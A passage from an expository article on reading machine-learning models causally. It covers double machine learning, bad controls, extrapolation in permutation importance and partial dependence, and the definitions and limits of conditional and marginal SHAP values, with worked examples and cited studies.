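Ad spend has no hidden confounder. In the simulation it equals between 90% and 99% of the customer's monthly usage, plus 1 if the last upgrade was less than two periods ago and another 1 if it was less than one period ago. Monthly usage and a recent upgrade both raise the chance of renewal, and the model has both as features. A perfect model would therefore make the same prediction whatever the ad spend, so its what-if run would correctly show an effect of zero.

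XGBoost did not find that model because of regularisation, which means techniques that keep a learning algorithm from fitting the noise in its data, such as limiting the size of each tree or stopping training early. These techniques favour simple models, and ad spend makes a simple model possible. Testing whether ad spend exceeds 1 picks out exactly the tenth of customers with the most recent upgrades, who get the largest boost to renewal. Below 1, ad spend follows monthly usage almost perfectly. Ad spend therefore contains much of the information about both upgrades and usage, so using it helps a lot when a tree can apply only two tests.

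This is harmless for forecasting, and Dillon and colleagues consider it useful for making robust predictions. When someone reads the model causally, it is more dangerous than the bug reports because it looks reasonable. Everyone would question advice to add bugs, but the company would probably follow advice to spend more on advertising and learn of the mistake only when the extra renewals failed to appear.

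Sales calls overlap with interactions for a different reason. In the simulation, interactions are the sales calls plus a few other contacts, and they make renewal more likely, so they are a mediator between calls and renewal. By the simulation's equations, about an eighth of a call's total effect is direct, two fifths passes through interactions, and nearly all the rest comes from increasing the customer's need for the product. XGBoost assigned most of the effect shared by the two features to interactions and so underestimated the effect of calls. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a new model with sales calls as its only feature, its estimate came much closer to the true total effect. That model works because nothing in the graph affects the number of sales calls, so there is no confounding to adjust for.

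The two overlaps look alike in the data but need opposite treatment. The analyst must adjust properly for monthly usage and last upgrade to estimate the effect of ad spend, but must leave out interactions to estimate the total effect of sales calls. The cases differ only in which feature causes which, and the analyst has to know that from outside the data.

A what-if run on the economy feature doesn't require the same caution, because the feature shares no causes with renewal and barely overlaps with any other feature. The model's estimate of its effect is therefore not mixed with the effects of something else. Dillon and colleagues note that features this independent are uncommon unless an experiment produced them.

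### Double machine learning

For a feature like ad spend, whose confounders are all in the data, Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning. The analyst names one feature as the treatment, chooses the confounders, and then takes three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the treatment from the confounders, and subtract its prediction from each case's actual treatment.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the same confounders, without the treatment, and subtract its prediction from each case's actual outcome.
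3. Fit a straight line that predicts the differences from step 2 using the differences from step 1. Its slope is the estimated effect.

The differences are called residuals. A treatment residual is the part of the treatment that the confounders do not account for. If the treatment has an effect, people who received more of it than predicted from their confounders should also have outcomes that differ from those predicted.

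The 1,000 customers of the small discount example, with need now recorded, show the arithmetic. Of the customers with the need, 20% have a discount and 72% renew. Of those without it, 80% have a discount and 38% renew. Subtracting these rates gives the residuals:

| Need | Discount | Customers | Discount residual | Average renewal residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | +0.8 | +0.08 |
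| yes | no | 400 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| no | yes | 400 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| no | no | 100 | −0.8 | −0.08 |

In every row the renewal residual is a tenth of the discount residual, so the slope is 0.10, which is the causal effect.

Averaging what-if runs over a single good model would give the same answer here, so the second model may seem unnecessary. Its purpose is to limit the damage from regularisation. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from the equation

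Y = θD + g(X) + noise,

where D is the treatment, θ its effect, and g(X) the contribution of the confounders. The obvious approach is to estimate g with machine learning, subtract it from Y, and attribute the remainder to D. But regularisation biases the estimate of g, and the bias passes into θ. In double machine learning, the bias that remains depends on the error of the outcome model multiplied by the error of the treatment model. The product of two small errors is much smaller than either.

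Suppose regularisation pulls the estimates for the two groups of customers three percentage points towards the average. The single-model approach then estimates the renewal rates without a discount as 0.67 and 0.33, when they are really 0.7 and 0.3, and the discount's effect as 0.082. Double machine learning, with three-point errors in both of its models, estimates the effect as 0.094. If more data halves all the three-point errors, the single-model estimate is still off by 0.009 and the double machine learning estimate by less than 0.002.

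Chernozhukov and colleagues add a safeguard called cross-fitting. A flexible model partly memorises the cases it was fitted to, so its residuals for those cases are misleading. The analyst splits the data in half, fits the models on one half and computes residuals on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) compares estimators with and without each safeguard in simulations of average treatment effects, and only those with both are reliable.

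Dillon and colleagues applied the method to ad spend, with the other seven features as controls, and found no evidence of an effect (P-value 0.85). If the true effect were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. A high P-value does not prove that an effect is zero, but here the equations show that it is.

The same procedure estimated a large negative effect for the discount. The seven other features only partly reveal a customer's need, so a customer whose discount is larger than those features would suggest is still likely to be one the sales staff judged to have little need. The discount residual is therefore confounded in the same way as the discount itself. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out that double machine learning, like any back-door adjustment, cannot reduce the bias from unmeasured confounders.

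*Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (Naimi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to data on 7,923 women in their first pregnancy. Preeclampsia, a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure, developed in 6.6% of those who ate a lot of vegetables and 9.3% of the others. Adjusting for dozens of characteristics reduced the difference from 2.7 cases per 100 to 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 2.9. Two other doubly robust methods gave differences of 1.0 and 1.2, with intervals that included zero, so it is unclear whether the remaining difference is real. The residual method also assumes that the effect is about the same for everyone.

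### Adjusting for the wrong features

An analyst who doesn't know the causal graph must still decide which features to control for. Dillon and colleagues suggest that including a doubtful feature is generally safer than leaving it out, because adjusting wrongly tends to hide or split up real effects, while failing to adjust tends to make effects appear that do not exist.

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) give reason to doubt this advice in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*. They simulated 1,000 cases with 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1, and used a linear version of double machine learning to select controls. The estimates were unbiased when the relevant controls were ordinary confounders. They then replaced the confounders with "bad controls", which create bias when adjusted for. One type is a mediator that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, like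 homework in the tutoring example. Including one such mediator among the candidates biased the estimated direct effect by 13%, and including ten biased it by 53%.

The other type affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but shares one hidden cause with each. Adjusting for it opens a path between the two hidden causes. One such variable produced a bias of about 5%, and ten produced 12%. This type of variable can precede the treatment, so the common rule of adjusting only for variables recorded before the treatment does not exclude it. The algorithm tends to select bad controls because it selects confounders by their strong correlation with the treatment, and bad controls are strongly correlated with it too.

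Hünermund and colleagues also estimated the wage gap between American men and women in six surveys from 1981 to 2011. With the original study's controls, double machine learning gave similar gaps to ordinary regression. Adding marital status, which the original study had left out because it probably depends on women's decisions about work, made the gaps 10.6% larger on average than in the ordinary regression. One doubtful control among many can therefore change the answer noticeably, and a long list of candidates is more likely to include at least one of the wrong kind. The true gap is unknown, so this does not prove that the larger figures are wrong.

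### Records unlike any in the data

Correlated features cause a further problem, even when the question isn't causal. In the subscriber simulation, two customers with the same usage and the same time since their last upgrade can differ in ad spend by at most 0.09, on a scale that runs almost to 3. Suppose an analyst takes a customer whose last upgrade was ten periods ago and raises only her ad spend, from 0.5 to 1.5. No customer in the data has that combination of values, and none could. The model's prediction for her is an extrapolation, so it depends on how the algorithm handles combinations it wasn't trained on.

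Double machine learning has the same limit. It estimates the effect of ad spend from those small leftover differences, and its prediction for a large budget increase assumes that the effect is linear.

An extreme case shows how much freedom the algorithm has. Let two features, x and z, be equal in every record, and let the outcome equal their common value. The following models all fit the data perfectly:

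- f = x
- f = z
- f = (x + z)/2
- f = 2x − z

A what-if run that adds 1 to x and leaves z alone changes the four predictions by 1, 0, 0.5 and 2. No test on cases like those in the data can show which model is better, because all four make identical predictions for such cases. Which model is chosen depends on the algorithm, which may, for example, spread weight evenly over similar features. When the correlation is strong but not perfect, only the few cases in which x and z differ provide evidence about which model is right.

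Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, examine this problem in permutation importance. An analyst computes this popular measure by shuffling one column across the cases and recording how much the model's error grows. Shuffling breaks the link between that column and the other features, so a shuffled table of people may include children listed as retired. Partial dependence plots also break this link.

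The paper's first version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), shows how two kinds of model behave in regions without data. In its simulation, the outcome equals x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁ but does not affect the outcome. On a plot of x₂ against x₁, the cases lie close to a diagonal line, and the corner with high x₁ and low x₂ is empty.

A random forest divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. In some of its trees, the rectangle that covers the empty corner contains cases with a similarly high x₁. In others, it contains cases with a similarly low x₂, whose outcomes are low. The forest averages its trees, so lowering x₂ in a record with high x₁ lowers the prediction, and x₂ seems to matter although it is irrelevant. One hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind failed differently.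 Their predictions were similar near the diagonal but increasingly different away from it, so the result of a what-if run there would depend on which network the analyst used.

Extrapolation affects some models more than others, and a good test score doesn't protect against it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted three models to the Boston house-price data. The most accurate on test data was a linear regression with a term for each pair of features, which explained about 92% of the variation in prices. It predicted a price of 6.0 for one area's houses, close to the recorded 8.8. But when the researchers edited that area's record to compute SHAP values, some of the predictions were far outside the range of real prices, including one of about −1,000. Extrapolation had little effect on the results for the neural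 network and the random forest, which were less accurate on the test data.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) judges an explanation by how well one can reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Partial dependence is provably optimal by this standard when the features are independent, but it can fail completely when they are correlated. For one model on one real dataset, the reconstruction was so much worse than guessing the model's average prediction that the study dropped the dataset to keep a single result from dominating its averages.

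To stay closer to the data, an analyst can draw each case's curve only over values that occur together with its other features. If those partial curves were averaged, the partial dependence plot would still be misleading, because cases with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, and the average would attribute the influence of x₂ to x₁. For importance scores, an analyst can shuffle a column only among cases whose other features are similar, or train a new model on the shuffled data and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation and low after retraining, presumably because other features contain much of the same information.

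All these alternatives for importance scores need at least one additional model, either of the outcome or of how the features depend on one another. They also measure only how useful a feature is for prediction. If the company retrained the subscriber model without the discount, it would probably predict renewals less well, because the discount carries information about need that the company records nowhere else. That drop in accuracy would not show whether discounts help.

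### Plots that can be made to look neutral

A model's owner can also change its predictions for unrealistic records on purpose, since they hardly affect its accuracy. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) demonstrated this on car insurance claims and on COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending. The altered models kept almost all of the original predictions for real people, including the discriminatory ones. They differed mainly on combinations of features that rarely or never occur. A partial dependence plot includes these combinations in its average, so changing their predictions made the plots for the sensitive features look neutral.

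This matters for oversight because American insurance regulators' guidelines say that companies that set prices with tree-based models should supply plots of how each feature relates to the outcome. A flat curve for a sensitive feature doesn't show that the feature has no influence on what real customers pay. Even without manipulation, the curve may be flat because the feature raises the prediction for some customers and lowers it for others.

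## What does a SHAP value compute?

A what-if run shows how a prediction changes when you edit an input. SHAP instead addresses why one customer's prediction is higher or lower than the average prediction, by dividing the difference among the features.

The method of division comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied how to share a team's earnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. His solution was to add the players one at a time, record how much each one changes the earnings, and average that amount over every possible order. In SHAP the players are the features and the earnings are the prediction.

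The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials give the share of the M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

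*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses the example of a model that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected prediction is 40 if we know only about the fever, 40 if we know only about the cough, and 80 if we know about both. The fever therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average, 30. The cough also gets 30, and the two values add up to the 60-point difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split.

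### The axioms and the value function

Shapley's formula is the only way of dividing the whole gap that meets three conditions, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list as follows:

- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
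- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and derived the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before.

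An older method for decision trees violates this condition because it follows the tree's tests in order and credits each feature with the change in the prediction at its own test. If the tree tests for fever first, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. Now suppose a cough adds an extra 10 points to the risk of anyone who has one, so the tree tests for cough first. Under the old method, cough's credit drops from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

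These axioms determine the shares only after someone has chosen a value function. A fitted model needs an entry for every feature, so the analyst has to fill in the missing ones and average the predictions. There are two main ways of doing this:

- Conditional SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It draws the missing features from cases that match this one on the known features.
- Marginal SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It draws the missing features from all cases, whatever the known features are.

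The conditional and marginal versions agree if the features are independent, as fever and cough are in the example, but generally differ otherwise. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Because this version is hard to estimate, they approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that the features are independent.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

A model with 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of features, too many to evaluate. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, works with any model and usually samples the sets. For each sampled set, it keeps the customer's own values for the features in the set, copies the others from past cases, and averages the model's predictions for the resulting records. Each prediction is a what-if run that changes several features at once. KernelSHAP then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts these averages from which features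 were in the set. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression's coefficients equal the Shapley values.

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for models made of decision trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes how the original version works. The algorithm follows the customer's branch when a tree splits on a known feature, but if the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by probabilities estimated from the training cases. It tracks all the sets of known features together as they pass down the tree, which avoids exponential growth in computation. Lundberg and colleagues report that it explains a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

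This version was meant to estimate conditional SHAP, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reports that it does so imperfectly. The paper also describes a second version, interventional TreeSHAP, which computes marginal SHAP from a set of background cases and had become the software's default. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the second version is fast because, for any one background case, only one combination of the relevant features leads to a given leaf of the tree.

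### The linear case

Marginal SHAP has a simple form for a linear model, f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + β_Mx_M. Let μᵢ be the average of feature i. A known feature contributes βᵢxᵢ to v(S), and a missing one contributes its average, βᵢμᵢ. Learning feature i therefore adds the same amount in every order:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

The model that included customers' need for the product was f = 0.3 + 0.4 × need + 0.1 × discount. Half of the customers have the need, half have a discount, and the average prediction is 0.55. For a customer with both, the prediction is 0.80, which is 0.25 above the average. The SHAP value of her need is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the SHAP value of her discount is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

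Removing the discount from her record would lower her prediction by 0.10, twice the discount's SHAP value. The figures differ because SHAP compares her with an average over all customers, half of whom have a discount. If 90% of customers had one, the discount's SHAP value would be only 0.01, even though the model and the what-if result would be the same. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is the change in the prediction when the feature moves from its average to its actual value. A company considering some other change has to compute the effect of that change separately.

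A feature at its average gets a SHAP value of zero, no matter how strongly the prediction depends on it. Suppose a model lowers the predicted probability of renewal by 0.01 for each dollar of the monthly charge, and the average charge is $60. A customer who pays $60 has a SHAP value of zero for the charge, but raising it to $70 in her record would lower her prediction by 0.10. A customer who pays $40 has a SHAP value of +0.20, but raising the charge would still lower the prediction. The sign of a SHAP value therefore doesn't show which way to move the feature.

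### What should replace a missing feature?

Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to argue for marginal SHAP. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal to each other. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the case (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | v, conditional | v, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
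| both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional SHAP, x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first, because knowing x₂ means knowing x₁, and nothing if it comes second. Its SHAP value is therefore 1/4, the same as x₁'s. Under marginal SHAP, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2. The dummy axiom still holds under conditional SHAP because it applies only to features that add nothing to v, and x₂ adds to v even though f does not use it.

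Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation, is the right definition. They distinguish a true feature from the value entered for it in the model. If an analyst sets some of the entries by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, because changing one entry doesn't change the others. The model's expected output under that intervention is exactly the marginal value function, and computing it doesn't require a causal graph of the world.

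Marginal SHAP is often called interventional SHAP because it intervenes on the model's inputs and measures the change in the model's output. For a customer with a discount, the discount-only model predicts 0.48, against an average of 0.55. The interventional SHAP value of her discount is therefore −0.07, although giving discounts raises renewals. Researchers add to the confusion by using the same notation, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], for causal Shapley values, a separate method that intervenes on the real features, where changing one feature can change others.

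Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, taking βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct value. Marginal SHAP came closer to it, but that formula is the marginal SHAP value by definition. Someone who prefers conditional SHAP would reject that standard, so the experiment can't settle the dispute.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland sought to correct the independence assumption and developed several ways of estimating conditional SHAP. One method gives more weight in the average to past cases that closely match the customer on the known features.

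Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the fullest argument for staying close to the data in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Marginal SHAP combines values from different cases, so it relies on the model's extrapolations to records that could not occur. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features, of which 1% were outliers. In ordinary cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value. In outliers, the first five features had the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

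They also show that marginal SHAP can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that it no longer responded to the entry for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero. That value is correct in the sense that the adjusted network doesn't use the entry for sex. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks, which reflects the fact that the adjusted network still treats men and women much as the original did, because other features reveal a person's sex.

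Conditional SHAP can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested conditional SHAP on classifiers that depended only on race, and it gave similar importance to race and to unused columns correlated with race. An auditor would learn that the predictions are associated with race, but not which column produces them. The paper proposes a compromise that restricts the calculation to realistic records.

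### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-written by two of SHAP's developers, argues that neither version of SHAP is right in general. It recommends marginal SHAP for explaining a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the relationships in the data.

A linear model shows how marginal and conditional SHAP differ. Suppose f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. At the point (1, 1, 1), the marginal SHAP values equal the coefficients, 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, their conditional SHAP values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. Both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

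As an example of explaining a model, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then set the features to their averages one after another in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the scale they used, and in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is how far the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The test measured only predicted risk, so it doesn't show that an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

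Researchers compared conditional and marginal SHAP as ways to learn about the data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it shared the credit within each group. Marginal SHAP did about as well as this when they instead used an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while conditional SHAP needed six hours of computing to prepare.

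Sharing credit this way produces a better list of candidates for laboratory tests, but it doesn't show which gene in a group is the cause. Every causal gene was also among the 1,000 features, so the simulation had no hidden confounders, which real data may contain.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to Chen and colleagues' view that explaining the model is the best choice for most applications. A model's effects on people depend on the population it is used on, and marginal SHAP leaves out the relationships among that population's features.

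### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues think that choosing either marginal or conditional SHAP creates problems. Marginal SHAP depends on how the model extrapolates, and a model's owner can exploit this to hide discrimination. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and its results depend on which features are included.

The fever example shows the second problem if we add a column that always equals the cough column. Under conditional SHAP, Kumar and colleagues' formulas then give the fever 33.3 points, up from 30, and each cough column 13.3. The cough's combined share falls from 30 to 26.7, although every patient's prediction is the same. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about a sensitive feature if only one of them counted a duplicate column as a separate feature.

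Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a fatal flaw, because each is meaningful when used for the right purpose. This answers the complaint that SHAP is ambiguous, but it doesn't remove the dependence on extrapolation or on the list of features. They themselves say that SHAP works best when the features are independent.

Correlated features also make ranking difficult, because equally good models can rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can match each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. An analyst who retrains a model may therefore get a different ranking even if the data and accuracy haven't changed.

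### Impossibility theorems

SHAP can mislead someone about a model even when the features are uncorrelated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only a feature's SHAP value and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in that feature, such as whether the prediction rises or falls when the feature increases.

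Their main theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function and its own distribution. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
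- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the SHAP value is reliably better than guessing. In the worst case, the probability of recognising a rising model and the probability of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

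When a model has only one feature, the SHAP value at x is f(x) minus the average of f. Suppose two models make the same prediction at x, but one is rising there and the other is falling. We can give them the same average by changing the functions far from x, and their SHAP values at x are then identical. More generally, any local behaviour is compatible with any SHAP value.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where anyone who knows a feature's average can recover its coefficient from the formula above, unless the feature is exactly at its average. It also doesn't cover conditional SHAP when features are correlated, because the method then isn't linear in the required sense, as shown by the share it gives x₂ in Janzing and colleagues' example. When features are independent, conditional SHAP equals marginal SHAP and has the same problem.

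The theorem shows that being complete and linear doesn't make a SHAP value informative about local changes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) overstate this result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Marginal SHAP is a counterexample because it is both complete and linear.

Since a worst-case theorem might not matter in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They tested whether SHAP values could show, for each feature, if increasing it would raise the prediction and if the prediction was sensitive to it at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better.

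The paper's result about direction is partly due to its reading of a large positive SHAP value as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the prediction. That reading can fail even for a linear model, as with the customer who pays less than the average charge. The direction test is a fair test of how people use SHAP, but not of all the information in a SHAP value. The sensitivity test used only the size of the value, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

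Their remedy is to change the feature many times and record the model's predictions. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms, provided the prediction can't change faster than the inputs. Each evaluation is a what-if run, so what-if runs are a better tool than SHAP for finding out how a model responds to a particular change in its inputs.

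### What a SHAP value of zero means

People often read a SHAP value near zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria for cancer trials could be relaxed. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of how much a treatment improved survival.

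In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out that saying a feature "doesn't matter" can mean several things: the model ignores it, it is statistically unrelated to the outcome, an analyst could drop it without making the best possible predictions worse, or changing its value in the world would not affect the outcome. They call each of these a null, and ask which null a method establishes when it gives a feature a score of zero.

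For Shapley values the guarantee runs in one direction. A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero, but a feature with a value of zero may still add something to some sets, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a model predicts recovery from two independent features, each present in half of the patients:

| Illness | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
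| severe | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| mild | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The average predicted chance of recovery is 0.60. For a severely ill patient who took the drug, adding the drug information first lowers the expected prediction from 0.60 to 0.55. Adding it after the severity of the illness raises the prediction from 0.45 to 0.50. The drug's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, yet removing the drug from this patient's record would lower the prediction from 0.50 to 0.40.

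Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that exact cancellation is common. But a SHAP value can also be zero without any cancellation, as with any feature at its average in a linear model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives further examples, using a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In some models, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

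SHAP values are also an unreliable guide to which features to drop. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome. Once a model includes X₃, adding X₁ doesn't improve its predictions. But a Shapley value based on predictive accuracy averages over all sets of features, including those without X₃, so X₁ still gets a positive value. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) also conclude that removing a feature with a high Shapley value may do no harm, and they add that removing one with a low value can make the predictions worse.

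## Why can SHAP credit a feature that has no effect?

SHAP can give a large value to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In the subscriber simulation, the fitted model relied on bug reports because of hidden common causes, and on ad spend because regularisation favoured a simple model. Better data would fix the first problem, and a better model would fix the second. But even with complete data and a perfect model, SHAP can credit a feature that has no effect, because a feature unrelated to the outcome can improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable, and an accurate model should use it.

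### A big breakfast before a blood test

In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, breakfast is a suppressor. Their full equation for a patient's glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Whatever they ate, 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 25, so differences in breakfast make the readings vary as much as the noise does (0.4 × 25 = 10).

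Suppose two patients both have a reading of 130, but the first ate 20 units of carbohydrate and the second ate 100. Bayes' rule gives the first patient's probability of diabetes in three steps:

1. Her expected reading is 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. The actual reading is 37 above the first figure and 3 below the second.
2. With normally distributed noise, the likelihood of a deviation d is proportional to exp(−d²/200). Her reading is therefore exp((37² − 3²)/200) = exp(6.8), or about 900 times, as likely with diabetes as without it.
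3. Her odds of diabetes before the test were 0.15/0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying them by the ratio from step 2 gives odds of about 158 to 1, which is a probability of 0.994.

The second patient's expected readings are 125 and 165. The ratio is exp((5² − 35²)/200) = exp(−6), so her probability of diabetes is 0.0004. Changing the first patient's carbohydrate entry from 20 to 100 in a what-if run therefore moves the predicted probability from 0.994 to 0.0004, even though breakfast doesn't affect diabetes.

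SHAP values show the same pattern. For a model that outputs these exact probabilities, the expected prediction is 0.15 whether we know nothing about the patient or only her breakfast, and 0.18 if we know only that her reading is 130. For the first patient, the breakfast adds nothing if we learn it before the reading and 0.82 if we learn it after, so its conditional SHAP value is the average, +0.41. The second patient's large breakfast gets −0.09.

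Marginal SHAP doesn't avoid the problem. In log odds, the model is linear:

0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7.

The formula for linear models gives carbohydrate a marginal SHAP value of −0.16 × (carbohydrate − 60), which is +6.4 for the first patient and −6.4 for the second. The glucose reading gets only +6.0 for each patient.

The causal graph is Carbohydrate → Glucose ← Diabetes. Glucose is a collider, so holding it fixed makes carbohydrate and diabetes dependent, which is called collider bias. Nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so there is no hidden confounder. An accurate model would make the same predictions even if the hospital assigned breakfasts at random. The causal reading fails because the model adjusts for glucose, which breakfast affects. This violates the first part of the back-door criterion.

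The model is also right to use breakfast as a predictor. With glucose alone, the best model would rank a randomly chosen diabetic patient below a randomly chosen non-diabetic one 2.3% of the time. Adding breakfast reduces this to 0.2%.

### Linear weights and other explanation methods

Brain researchers met this problem in linear models. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two measurement channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads the weights as a map of brain activity would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon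 who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

Ignoring features with small weights doesn't help. In the paper's second example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class being predicted and the other has 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal, so the second channel's score becomes zero.

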